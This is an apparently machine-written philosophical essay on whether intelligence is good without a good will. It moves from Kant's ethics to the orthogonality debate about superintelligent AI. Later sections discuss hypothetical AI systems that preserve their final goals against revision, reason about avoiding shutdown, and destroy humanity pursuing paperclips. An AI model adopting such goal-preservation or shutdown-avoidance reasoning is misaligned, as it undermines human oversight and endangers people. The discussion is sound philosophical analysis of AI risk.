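| Direction of will (*w*) | Capability (*c*) | *V* if *b* = 0 | *V* if *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
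| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| −0.5 | 10 | −5 | −3 |
| −0.5 | 20 | −10 | −6 |

In the last column, intelligence is good in itself even in the villain, but making him more intelligent still makes things worse, taking *V* from −3 to −6. More intelligence would make things better overall only if *b* were greater than 0.5. So if his will is −0.5 and his growing intelligence makes things worse, we can conclude that *b* is less than 0.5, but not that it is zero. Misuse alone therefore can't show that intelligence has no value in itself.

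We can't find *b* by comparing the villain with someone whose good will is as strong as the villain's ill will, because we can't observe *V*. Suppose both have a capability of 20. If *b* is zero, *V* is 10 for the well-meaning person and −10 for the villain, which cancel out. If *b* is 0.2, the values are 14 and −6, which leaves a surplus. We can count the lives that one person saves and the money that the other steals, but those counts leave out any value that intelligence has in itself. To include that value, we would already have to know how much intelligence was worth.

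### Does intelligence keep its value in bad hands?

Even if we knew the total value of every case, we would not know how much of it belonged to the intelligence itself, because Hurka describes two ways to divide a total between a whole and its parts. On the holistic interpretation, each part keeps the value it would have alone, and any extra value or disvalue belongs to the combination. On the variability interpretation, a part can itself become better or worse when it joins the whole.

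On the holistic interpretation, the villain's total of −6 is the sum of 4 for his intelligence and −10 for its combination with a bad will. On the variability interpretation, his intelligence is itself worth −6 because his will is bad.

G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value never changes, although its contribution to a larger whole can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Dancy thinks that even intrinsic value can change from good to bad depending on the context. Kant's remark that the talents themselves can become evil sounds closer to Dancy's view, though Kant would not call the changing value intrinsic.

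Hurka suggests that we can sometimes choose between the two interpretations by asking what we ought to feel. If a criminal's pain became purely good when he deserved it, we ought simply to enjoy it. Hurka thinks the best response is sombre, because somebody is suffering even though justice is being done. This suggests that the pain is still bad as pain. A sadist's pleasure may be different. Some philosophers think there is nothing good about it, even as pleasure.

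The same test gives an unclear answer for intelligence. Many people who read about an ingenious bank robbery disapprove of it but also admire it a little. If the admiration is appropriate, the robbers' intelligence may have kept some value of its own. If it is a mistake, like being glad that a torturer is enjoying his work, intelligence may be worth nothing when people use it this way. Kant's description of the villain as immediately more abominable shows no hint of admiration. But admiration is weak evidence either way, since we may be admiring how difficult the robbery was, or thinking of what the robbers could have done with their lives.

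Philosophers also disagree about whether something can be valuable for its own sake and yet owe that value to its surroundings. Olson (2004), in *Intrinsicalism and conditionalism about final value*, argues that it can, partly because he thinks the opposing view is too indiscriminate. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the usual examples, including Princess Diana's dress, can't be valuable for their own sake. If Tucker is right, a defender of Kant can't use these examples to show that intelligence might be valuable for its own sake but only on a condition.

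### What the model leaves out

The model measures benefit and harm, not moral worth in Kant's sense. A person with the best possible will but no capability scores zero, and so does the forger who never sells a painting, though Kant would judge them very differently. The surgeon who works only for fame scores well because *w* depends on her aim of curing people, not on her motive for pursuing it.

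We also couldn't fix this by adding a number for moral worth. Kant says we should value a good will "incomparably higher" than anything it could bring about. He also says all rational beings, even those without a good will, have a dignity above all price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that he can't have meant an ordinary value that we could add to others. If every rational being had an infinite amount of such value, our world would be the best possible one simply because it contains some rational beings, and Kant rejected that conclusion. On this reading, he was concerned with how we ought to treat rational beings.

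The model also ignores mistakes and luck, which can make a well-meaning agent's capability harmful.

### If intelligence and goodness always went together

Suppose every intelligent mind that ever existed had a good will, but only by coincidence. Premise 1 would still be true, because an intelligent villain could have existed. Nobody would ever have seen intelligence misused, so people would probably think it was good in itself.

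Even a perfect record of good use would not prove that intelligence is good in itself. If everyone's will is 0.5 and *b* is zero, *V* is 5 at a capability of 10 and 10 at a capability of 20. The results are the same if everyone's will is 0 and *b* is 0.5. The two cases differ only in what would happen if a villain appeared. With a will of −0.5 and a capability of 10, he would produce a value of −5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

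The case is harder if intelligence and a good will *have* to go together. Premise 1 is then false and the argument from misuse fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Kant describes a "holy" will, whose principles necessarily agree with the moral law. A being with such a will could never misuse its understanding. Kant could still say that its understanding is good because of the will that directs it, just as a candle would still need oxygen to burn if oxygen were everywhere.

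In this kind of dependence, one thing owes its goodness to another if the goodness of the second explains the goodness of the first, even if the two always occur together. But a Kantian could then no longer use clever villains as evidence and would need another argument, perhaps Korsgaard's about where justification stops.

Korsgaard, in a remark that Langton quotes, says that a conditional good is objectively good when its conditions are met. So if the condition for intelligence being good could never fail, it would hardly matter in practice whether intelligence is good in itself or only conditionally. We could welcome every increase in intelligence without first asking whose it was.

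### Does the good will win by definition?

The argument so far relies on the claim that a good will makes intelligence good. Alican (2022), in *What's So Good about the Good Will?*, argues that Kant is not justified in giving the good will this special status. A will can be good, bad or neutral. Kant picks out the good ones and calls them good without qualification, which Alican thinks is either trivial or a kind of trick.

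He compares Kant's claim about the good will to a claim about ice cream. The claim that ice cream is delicious without qualification could be false, but the claim that *delicious* ice cream is delicious without qualification is trivial, and he thinks Kant's claim is trivial in the same way. Aristotle and John Stuart Mill, by contrast, began with happiness, without first having to specify the good kind.

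If Alican is right, Kant's contrast between will and intelligence looks unfair, because it compares only good wills with intelligence in general, whether used well or badly. We could just as easily pick out *well-used* intelligence and call it always good.

The Kantian reply is that we can identify a good will by its principle, without first assuming that it is good. Timmermann explains in *The Law and the Good* that a will is good because a formal law determines it, and that human beings experience this law as an unconditional command. The law is formal in that it doesn't name any particular goal. It requires, roughly, that we act only on principles that we could also will everyone to follow. The forger fails this test because he relies on buyers' trust to sell his fakes, and that trust would disappear if everybody did the same.

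In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that an absolutely good will is one whose maxim (the principle it acts on) can always include itself regarded as a universal law. He calls this statement synthetic, meaning that it isn't true by definition, because we can't discover it just by analysing the concept of an absolutely good will.

Alican considers a version of this reply and accepts its account of what a good will is. But he thinks that explaining what makes a will good doesn't remove the qualification. If we explain that good posture means keeping the spine aligned in a way that protects the back, we are still talking about the good kind of posture. He points out that Kant himself writes of "a will that is good". In Alican's view, conformity with reason only describes in more detail which wills Kant has chosen.

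He is right that a good will is a kind of will, and that Kant chose it, but that choice does not settle whether its goodness depends on circumstances. A good memory is a kind of memory, and it is not good without limitation, since it can help someone hold a grudge. Peter Geach made a related point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports along with some objections. We can split "x is a yellow bird" into "x is a bird" and "x is yellow", but we can't split "x is a good singer" in the same way. So if a good will means one that is good *as a will*, the further claim that it is good in every circumstance is not trivial.

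Alican also asks how goodness can be intrinsic to a will when it isn't a natural part of one, any more than redness is part of being a triangle. This confuses what is intrinsic to a thing with what the thing could not exist without. Roundness is a standard example of an intrinsic property. A round piece of wax could have been square, but its roundness is still a fact about the wax alone. Similarly, a will could have had a different principle, but the principle it does have belongs to it. Well-used intelligence is different. The forger and the conservator could have exactly the same eye for detail, so what makes intelligence well used is a fact about the will that uses it.

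This answers the charge that the good will is unconditionally good only by definition, but it doesn't prove that a will with Kant's principle is good in every circumstance. Alican is right that the opening of the *Groundwork* assumes this.

If his objection succeeded, it would show only that the will, like intelligence, is neither good nor bad until we know more about it, not that intelligence is good in itself. Premises 1 and 2 could both still be true, since neither says that a good will is good unconditionally. The objection would mainly damage Korsgaard's argument, because justification could no longer stop at the good will.

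## Did Kant think a highly rational being could lack a good will?

The argument from misuse requires only that some intelligent people lack a good will, and Kant never doubted that many do. He also considered a stranger case, a being that reasons superbly but has no idea that morality exists. This case appears in a footnote to *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), also translated as *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*.

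Kant writes there (6:26) that "the most rational mortal being in the world" might still need desires to move it to act. It could reason perfectly about how to satisfy as many of its desires as possible without suspecting that there is a moral law that commands absolutely. He adds that if we did not find this law within ourselves, no amount of clever argument would lead us to it.

Kant seems to give a plain yes in this footnote, but eight years earlier he had argued that the moral law applies to every rational being with a will. Kahn reports in *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of ‘Humanity’* (2013) that some scholars regard the footnote as Kant's worst mistake. Whether he contradicted himself depends on what kind of reason the being in the footnote has.

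### Animality, humanity and personality

The footnote comes from the first part of the book, in which Kant asks whether human beings are good or evil by nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Religion* (2004), he wanted to know how much of the Christian doctrine of original sin agrees with a religion based on reason alone. He starts with what is good in us and lists three "predispositions", or built-in capacities of human nature that nobody can lose.

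Animality, which does not require reason, covers the drives to stay alive, to have and care for children, and to live with others. Gluttony and drunkenness can grow out of it, though Kant does not think it produces them by itself.

Kant uses "humanity" here in a special sense, to mean self-love that works by comparison. A clerk may be content with her salary until she learns that the man at the next desk earns more. Kant thinks people at first want only to be nobody's inferior, but this wish gradually turns into a craving to be superior, which can lead to envy and spite. Humanity requires practical reason, the reason we use in deciding what to do, but in humanity it only serves other motives.

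Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive for acting. Suppose the clerk notices that the firm has overpaid her and reports it simply because keeping the money would be wrong. She needs no desire to motivate her. Kant says that only personality is rooted in reason that is practical by itself, and that nothing evil can grow out of it.

In the footnote, Kant explains why he lists personality separately instead of treating it as part of humanity. He says that a being's having reason does not imply that its reason can move it to act merely by showing that a principle is fit to be a universal law, "at least, not so far as we can see". So he claims that we can't infer the moral capacity from the ability to reason, but he doesn't prove that a brilliant being without morality could exist.

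The being in the footnote can't be human, because Kant thinks that all humans, however wicked, have personality. It can't be evil either, because he connects personality with being accountable, and a being that had never heard of the moral law would not be defying it. It would lack a good will without having a bad one, which presumably puts it at 0 on Kant's scale, where *a* is good, 0 is the absence of good and −*a* is the opposite of good.

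### The physician, the poisoner and the nation of devils

Kant had already separated skill from goodness in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. A physician needs instructions for making a patient healthy, and a poisoner needs instructions for killing someone with certainty. Kant calls the two sets of instructions "of equal worth" insofar as each achieves its purpose perfectly (4:415). Whether the purpose is rational or good is a separate question. He complains that parents, who can't know what their children will want later in life, have them learn skills for all sorts of ends but commonly neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having.

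Prudence, in its narrowest sense, is skill in choosing the means to one's own happiness. It includes fitting one's various aims together so that they bring a lasting advantage. Someone who can manipulate other people but can't combine his aims in this way is, in Kant's words, "clever and sly" but on the whole imprudent. Even real prudence is not virtue, since Kant says that making a man sharp-witted about his own advantage is different from making him virtuous. He objects to theories that base morality on one's own happiness partly because they put the motives for virtue and vice in the same class and teach us only to calculate better.

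In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant applies the same idea to a whole society. He argues that even a "nation of devils" could establish a state, "if only they possess understanding" (8:366), against the many people who said that a republic would need citizens who were angels. The devils all need laws to survive, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. They therefore need a constitution that sets their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions. For example, if each devil wants to evade his own taxes but wants the others to pay theirs, they would all vote for tax inspectors.

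Understanding and coercive laws make the devils good citizens, but Kant doesn't claim that either makes them good. He thinks existing states already work a little like this, since people's outward behaviour comes fairly close to what justice requires, though their inner morality is not the cause. He expects a good constitution to improve a people's morals, not the other way round.

The example of the devils is limited evidence about very rational beings, because Kant is solving a political problem and requires only that the devils have enough understanding to run a state. But he does call them rational beings, and he sees no difficulty in their planning well while having bad wills.

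He also says that politics requires us to be as prudent as serpents, and that morality requires, "as a limiting condition" on this prudence, that we be as innocent as doves. In a footnote to the preface of the *Religion*, he similarly says that skill in the arts and sciences is good only if its use does not conflict with the moral law. That condition is milder than the one in the opening of the *Groundwork*. The surgeon who works only for fame fails the *Groundwork* condition, but her use of her skill need not conflict with the moral law.

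### Freedom and the moral law

The main evidence that every rational being must know about morality comes from the third section of the *Groundwork*, where Kant argues that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same" (4:447).

Kant defines a will as a rational being's power to cause things. It is free if it can do so without anything outside it determining what it does, and here he counts a person's desires as outside influences. A free will must still follow some law, because every kind of cause does. This can't be a law of nature, since something else would then determine the will, so the will must give a law to itself. Kant takes this to mean acting only on principles that could also serve as universal laws, which is his basic principle of morality.

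The last step is the hardest to accept, because someone could agree that a free will needs a law of its own and still ask why it has to be a law that everybody could follow. Tenenbaum writes in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III* that all commentators agree Kant's mature works contain some version of the claim that freedom and the moral law imply each other, which Henry Allison named the Reciprocity Thesis. They disagree about how Kant gets from one to the other.

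Kant then extends the argument to all rational beings with a will. When we reason about what to do, we can't regard our own judgments as steered from outside. If a man deciding whether to lend money to a friend came to believe that a drug was producing his answer, he could no longer treat it as his own conclusion. A rational being must therefore assume it is free when it acts. Kant thinks this is enough, because the laws that would bind a truly free being also bind one that can't help acting as if it were free.

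A being can be *under* the moral law without obeying it. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that a person may know that an action is good and still act on a principle opposed to it. His argument about freedom therefore allows for brilliant villains. It casts doubt only on the possibility of the being in the footnote, which reasons brilliantly but has no inkling of the moral law.

Kant himself noticed that the argument can look circular, because we seem to call ourselves free in order to think of ourselves as subject to the moral law, and then say we are subject to it because we are free. He answers that we can look at ourselves from two standpoints. From one, our actions are events in the natural world, caused by desires. From the other, we belong to what he calls the world of understanding, where reason gives the laws. We take up this second standpoint whenever we think of ourselves as free.

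As confirmation, Kant says that even "the most wicked scoundrel", if he is used to reasoning at all, wishes he were honest and kind when he sees examples of these qualities. This is a psychological claim, and even one scoundrel who reasons but never has this wish would count against it.

Kant still held the central idea when he wrote the *Religion*. A few pages after the footnote, he says (6:35) that human reason could never destroy the authority of the moral law or deny that we are bound by it. Thinking of oneself as free yet exempt from the law would mean imagining a cause that works without any laws, which he calls a self-contradiction. The *Groundwork* makes the same argument, so it is less likely that he had changed his mind about freedom by the time he wrote the footnote.

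### Knowing the law and ranking it second

If everyone knows the moral law, Kant has to explain how anyone can be evil. He rejects two explanations. The first is natural desire, which is not enough to explain evil because we are not responsible for having such desires, and a creature with nothing else would be only an animal. The second is a reason free of the moral law. This would make opposition to the law itself a motive, and anyone with that motive would be a devilish being. Kant denies that any human being is like that.

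Kant's own explanation is that an evil person ranks his motives wrongly. He says that even the most wicked man does not renounce the moral law as a rebel would. Good and evil men alike are moved by both respect for the law and self-love, which includes the wish to be happy. The evil man makes his obedience to the law conditional on his happiness, whereas the good man pursues happiness only within the limits of the law.

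Suppose two accountants always tell the truth to the tax inspector. One would do so whatever the consequences for her. The other does so because lies are hard to keep consistent, as Kant observed, and finds honesty less stressful. They may behave identically for thirty years, but the second would lie if a lie were easy and profitable enough. Kant says that a person like this has a good character as far as experience can show, but an evil one underneath.

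Kant means the standard to be severe, though most of us would call the second accountant unreliable, not evil. He distinguishes three degrees of the tendency to evil. A frail person adopts good principles but is too weak to follow them. An impure person usually needs a motive in addition to duty to do what duty requires. A wicked person puts other motives ahead of the law. Kant thinks even the best people have this tendency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant: Radical Evil* explains that it does not amount to rejecting morality, because someone can accept moral requirements insofar as they are compatible with what he wants.

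Scholars disagree about where the tendency comes from. Allen Wood reads Kant as following Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought people are good by nature and society corrupts them. Grimm (2002), in *Kant's Argument for Radical Evil*, replies that Kant places the source before any contact with other people, in our having both animal inclinations and a reason that can grasp the moral law.

Later in the book, Kant says that people corrupt one another's moral dispositions, which supports Wood's reading. But he also says that we can detect this guilt in a person as early as freedom first shows itself, which fits Grimm's reading better. Neither Wood nor Grimm traces evil to intelligence. Kant says that we can't discover why anyone adopts the wrong ranking.

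He also doesn't think greater prudence would correct it. A heavy drinker may become temperate for the sake of his health, and a liar may become honest to protect his reputation. Kant says they have changed their practices but not their hearts. A change of heart requires what he calls a revolution in a person's disposition, which gradual improvement in conduct can't bring about while the underlying principle stays the same. If the second accountant became more intelligent, she might just become better at judging when a lie would benefit her.

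### Can the footnote and the *Groundwork* both be right?

The view that the footnote is a mistake depends on what "humanity" means. In several of Kant's other works, humanity is the power to set ends. To set ends, a being has to compare their value, which requires a standard of value. If Kant is right that morality is the foundation of all such standards, any being that can set ends must also be able to recognise and respond to morality. Kahn attributes the standard version of this argument to Wood and finds similar reasoning in Korsgaard. Kant seems to deny the argument's conclusion in the footnote, so interpreters who accept the argument think it kindest to ignore what he says there.

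Kahn replies that Kant uses the word more narrowly in the *Religion*. Kant says there that the reason involved in humanity only serves other motives. Kahn therefore takes it to be purely instrumental, finding the means to ends that desires supply. A being with only this kind of reason would not set its own ends, be free in Kant's sense, or have what he calls a will, so the argument of the *Groundwork* would not apply to it. As Kahn reads him, Kant is being modest about what we can know. It would be irrational for us to believe that we are such beings, but it is logically possible that we are.

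This fits what Kant says about the kind of reason each predisposition involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conception of reason goes well beyond Hume's, in which reason is a slave to the passions. But on Kahn's reading, Kant also thought that, for all we can tell, a rational being could exist whose reason only served its passions.

The line between choosing means and setting ends is harder to draw. The being in the footnote thinks about how to satisfy the greatest sum of its desires. A man who wants both to sail around the world and to watch his children grow up can't do this by choosing means alone, because he has to give up or postpone one of his ends. In another footnote, Kant says that rational self-love includes choosing the end that best agrees with our greatest and most lasting welfare. Yet he calls reason a "handmaid" to natural inclination here, and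 says that a principle adopted on such grounds has nothing to do with morality. He apparently thought that a being could do a good deal of sorting among its ends without any moral standard. Defenders of the standard view can answer that he was wrong about this.

Another of Kant's footnotes supports Kahn. In the *Groundwork*, Kant argues from freedom to the moral law, but in the *Religion* he says that we learn of our freedom *through* the law. He alludes to the tyrant Phalaris, notorious for roasting people inside a bronze bull, who orders a man to commit perjury. The man can't be sure that he would refuse, but he knows that he ought to, and he rightly concludes that he must be able to. The being in the earlier footnote has never suspected that there is a moral law, so it lacks this reason to think itself free.

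In these texts, Kant completely separates skill and prudence from a good will. He doesn't separate awareness of the moral law from *pure* practical reason, which can move someone to act without help from desire. A highly intelligent human being without a good will therefore knows the law but puts other motives ahead of it. Kant leaves open whether some other being could be highly intelligent without knowing the law, because he sees no reason why it couldn't.

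### Kant and Bostrom compared

The being in Kant's footnote resembles Bostrom's superintelligent sand-counter. Both are excellent at working out how to get what they want, but this skill doesn't determine whether their aims are good. Bostrom's argument that planning can serve any goal is essentially Kant's point about the physician and the poisoner. Bostrom also allows that a fully rational agent might need some faculty that a brilliant planner lacks, and personality, as Kant describes it, would be such a faculty.

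Kant's claim is weaker than Bostrom's, however. Bostrom says that high intelligence *could* go with more or less any final goal, while Kant says only that, as far as we can see, having reason does not imply having personality. Two things may have to go together even if we can't see why, just as a beginner in geometry may not see why the angles of a triangle have to add up to 180 degrees.

They also differ about which goals are possible. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that every dependent rational being, meaning one with needs, aims at its own happiness by natural necessity. Bostrom's machine aims only at counting sand. If happiness just means getting whatever one wants, the machine seeks happiness too, and the two views don't conflict. If it means something closer to well-being, Kant has to say either that such a machine is impossible or that it is not the kind of being he meant.

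Bostrom suggests that even in agents that know the moral law, a strong enough desire could override a moral belief. Kant also thinks such agents often do wrong, but he says a desire can determine a free will only when the person has made acting on it part of his principle. On this view, an evil person has decided to put his desires first rather than being overpowered by them. The moral law also remains one of his motives, so he could never care only about sand.

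Bostrom's "more or less any final goal" presumably includes doing wrong for its own sake. Kant says no human being has this goal. The devils in his nation of devils don't have it either, because they want safety and advantage, which makes them selfish in the ordinary human way. Kant explicitly rules out this goal only for human beings, but his argument that a free cause can't be exempt from the moral law would apply to any free agent.

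Anyone who wants to use Kant against Bostrom has to show that a sufficiently good planner would also be free in Kant's sense, or would at least have to think of itself as free. The *Groundwork* argues from freedom to the moral law, and in the footnote Kant declines to infer either one from skilful reasoning.

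## Would a sufficiently intelligent mind come to want what is good?

Kant left open whether a brilliant reasoner must have any moral sense. More recent writers have argued that very intelligent minds would, or probably would, end up with good goals. Most of these writers are concerned with artificial minds, and some claim much more than others.

### Hume, Kant and a "morality explosion"

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers what would happen if machines became better than people at designing machines. Each generation might then build a more intelligent one, a process the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks what such machines would value depends partly on who is right in an old disagreement between Hume and Kant.

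On the view he attributes to Hume, a system could have any values whatsoever, however intelligent and rational it is. Designers would then have to supply good values themselves, because more intelligence wouldn't produce them. If they program a machine directly, they might do this by choosing its utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the machine should prefer them. If the machine learns or evolves, they have less control and can only reward or select the behaviour they like. Good values could also be lost between generations of machines, for instance if a machine had to build a powerful successor quickly to deal with a crisis.

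Chalmers attributes to Kant the view that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational system would be fully moral. If intelligence increases with rationality, an intelligence explosion would then bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers sees a drawback for the designers, since later machines might reject the values of earlier ones as irrational. For example, a machine built to put its makers' country first might decide that national borders have no moral importance.

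Chalmers acknowledges that intelligence and rationality may not always occur together, that intelligence may not push values towards morality even if it affects them, and that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. The last doubt is serious because Kant separated skill and prudence from the reason that grasps the moral law. Kant was therefore less hopeful that cleverness leads to morality than the Kantian view in Chalmers's argument suggests.

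Chalmers leans towards Hume, but he doesn't think that settles how real machines will work. People who write about AI tend to picture a system that keeps its goals separate from its reasoning. He says in a note that such designs are certainly possible, at least for limited systems. But it isn't obvious that every AI will work this way, that human beings do, or that it is an effective way to build AI.

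### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for thinking AI could wipe out humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. People who defend this premise imagine something like a human mind but far better at nearly everything, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. The other premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, in which "intelligence" means only skill at finding means to a given goal, or instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion follows only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both.

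They find Bostrom's thesis doubtful if both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and change them. A mind that far surpassed us should be able to do this too.

If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. Programs already play Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game and realise, say, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think this broadly would consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

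They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The example supports them less than they need, because the general revises her aims only for the sake of winning, and nothing in the story makes her ask whether the war is just. She could be extremely flexible about her means without ever questioning her final goal.

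Olle Häggström develops this point in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would usually keep that goal. Suppose a paperclip-maker wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is deciding, its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't change. The exceptions are bargains like the one Miller and colleagues describe, where switching serves the old goal.

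Häggström also argues that the Go-playing machine can consider any thought we can, though it won't accept every thought it considers. More intelligent minds are less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, killing everyone doesn't have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent machine will see that. If the phrase means more suffering and less pleasure in the world, the machine can agree that killing everyone has negative utility without caring about it.

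The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant machine couldn't recognise that some goals are worthier than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. By that rule, anyone who gives up a goal because it is worthless never had it as a final goal, so final goals are stable more or less by definition. Häggström admits "a bit of circularity" here, since he assumes that such stable goals are possible.

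Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could probably revise its goals, but not that it would revise them for the better. Thinking about goals can also change them for the worse, as when a student who reads a lot of political theory becomes a terrorist. Müller and Cannon also accept that purely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so they don't claim that skill at prediction and planning leads to good goals.

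### Learning morality along with everything else

The philosopher Peter Railton approaches the question through learning. In an abstract in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, he describes evidence that foraging animals use general-purpose learning to build models of their surroundings. These models contain evaluations as well as descriptions. A bird might learn both where berries are and how much they are worth to it. Railton suggests that we think of moral cognition the way we think of cognition in general.

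Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, applies this approach to machines. He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to "detect and respond appropriately to" the ethically relevant features of situations, actions and agents. In a passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that this capacity may have a "root connection" with the capacity to respond properly to evidence. If so, ethical sensitivity could be a deep feature of machines with high general intelligence, and removing it would seriously damage their other abilities.

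A machine that manages a hospital will better predict which nurses will resign if it notices that the new rota is unfair, that the hospital has broken a promise about holidays, and that the staff on one ward are frightened of their supervisor. Railton also points to evidence from psychopaths, whose lack of moral concern seems to go with certain cognitive deficits.

The hospital example shows that a machine would benefit from noticing what is morally important, but it could notice without caring. A confidence trickster has to be alert to trust and gratitude because he makes his living by exploiting them. Railton's claim therefore depends on what he means by responding "appropriately". If he means judging situations correctly, the trickster has that capacity and uses it to cheat people. If he means acting well, the claim is about goals, but it needs more support, since the trickster seems to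 manage easily without acting well.

In reply to Railton's optimism about moral intuition, Greene (2017) argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. He draws on the distinction between model-based learning, which predicts what an action will lead to, and model-free learning, which values an action by how it turned out before. A child whose parents punished her for contradicting adults may grow up feeling that it is wrong to correct a doctor who is about to give the wrong drug.

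As Dung reads him, Railton claims that moral abilities would come with superintelligence by default. He doesn't say that every way of building a superintelligence would make it moral. The claim about defaults is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, but if it were true and those abilities brought good goals with them, we would have much less to fear from superintelligence.

### From mathematical truths to moral ones

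Another argument compares morality with mathematics. A sufficiently able mind could prove for itself that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If there are moral truths that thinking can reach, a superintelligence should discover those too.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accepts part of this. He says that, to the extent ethics is a "cognitive pursuit", a superintelligence could easily surpass us in the quality of its moral thinking, but that it would be up to the designers to specify its original motivations.

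The comparison with mathematics doesn't remove the need for that second step, because knowing a theorem doesn't make anyone do anything. An accountant can know exactly how much tax he owes and still hide the money. The comparison is also weaker than it looks as an account of moral knowledge, because no one has a test for moral claims comparable to checking a proof line by line. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a machine had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake that we couldn't follow.

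The argument from knowledge to good goals needs three premises, which Häggström set out in his 2019 paper: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a superintelligence can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be motivated to do it (moral internalism). Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it, but says that if it were true, most of his argument that a superintelligence would keep its goals would fail.

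Some of these premises are popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

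Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. They think a moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many allow that a stronger motive can override the moral one, as in Bostrom's reply about the sand-counting machine.

Even if all three premises were true, a superintelligence that wanted what is good might not be good for us. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If pleasure is the only thing that matters morally, a moral machine might rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. This would kill us all, because human brains are nowhere near the most efficient arrangement.

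### Dung's reply

Dung grants the argument the strongest form of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgment always motivates the person who makes it, and still rejects the conclusion. He asks us to consider amoralists. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give her friends wise advice without feeling any inclination to do what she says she ought to do. According to Dung, strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she is making real moral judgments. Perhaps she uses "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call right.

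The professor fails to make moral judgments because her words aren't connected to her motives in the right way, not because she isn't clever enough. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Strong internalism would imply only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

An internalist could answer that if the professor lacks a concept, there is something she doesn't know, and a superintelligence wouldn't have gaps in its knowledge. This is a fair answer if a mind must be moved by moral facts to grasp them fully. But then better prediction and planning might not fill the gap, just as reading about the colour red wouldn't let a blind person see it.

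Dung's reply to Railton and to Müller and Cannon depends on the difference between abilities and goals. A vegetarian chef may know how to roast a pig and have a big enough oven, but never have a reason to do it. Similarly, a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and fully able to reconsider its goals. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will rarely have an instrumental reason to replace that goal with a moral one, because doing so would usually result in fewer paperclips.

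Müller and Cannon had anticipated a reply like this. They agreed that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but said that anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it. Dung's professor helps make that argument by showing that even strong internalists can allow something very close to insight without motivation.

In this reply, Dung openly assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has, and says that the defence holds if this assumption is true. Hume would have accepted the assumption, but critics of Hume such as Nagel and Scanlon would not, and Dung gives them no new reason to change their minds.

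Humans are an obvious difficulty for the assumption. A banker may read about malaria, resign and train as a nurse, and it can be hard to find any older goal that this served. One of Dung's two answers is that people's final goals might be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, because the banker's new career would then have to be a roundabout way of getting food or air.

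Dung's other answer is that AI systems may differ from people because training may fix their final goals by a process unrelated to their own reasoning. This is more plausible, but it depends on how developers train their systems and how those systems turn out, so it can't show that intelligence in general leaves goals unchanged.

The idea that an agent would protect its goals is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that this claim may be too unclear to predict anything about real systems, and that it is weak on its best interpretation. If Arepo is right, we shouldn't assume that actual AI systems will hold on to their goals as firmly as the imaginary paperclip-maker, but we also shouldn't assume that their goals will change for the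 better.

Dung adds that to object successfully, a critic must show that certain final goals are necessary for having, or learning, certain problem-solving abilities.

### Values as a guide to what is relevant

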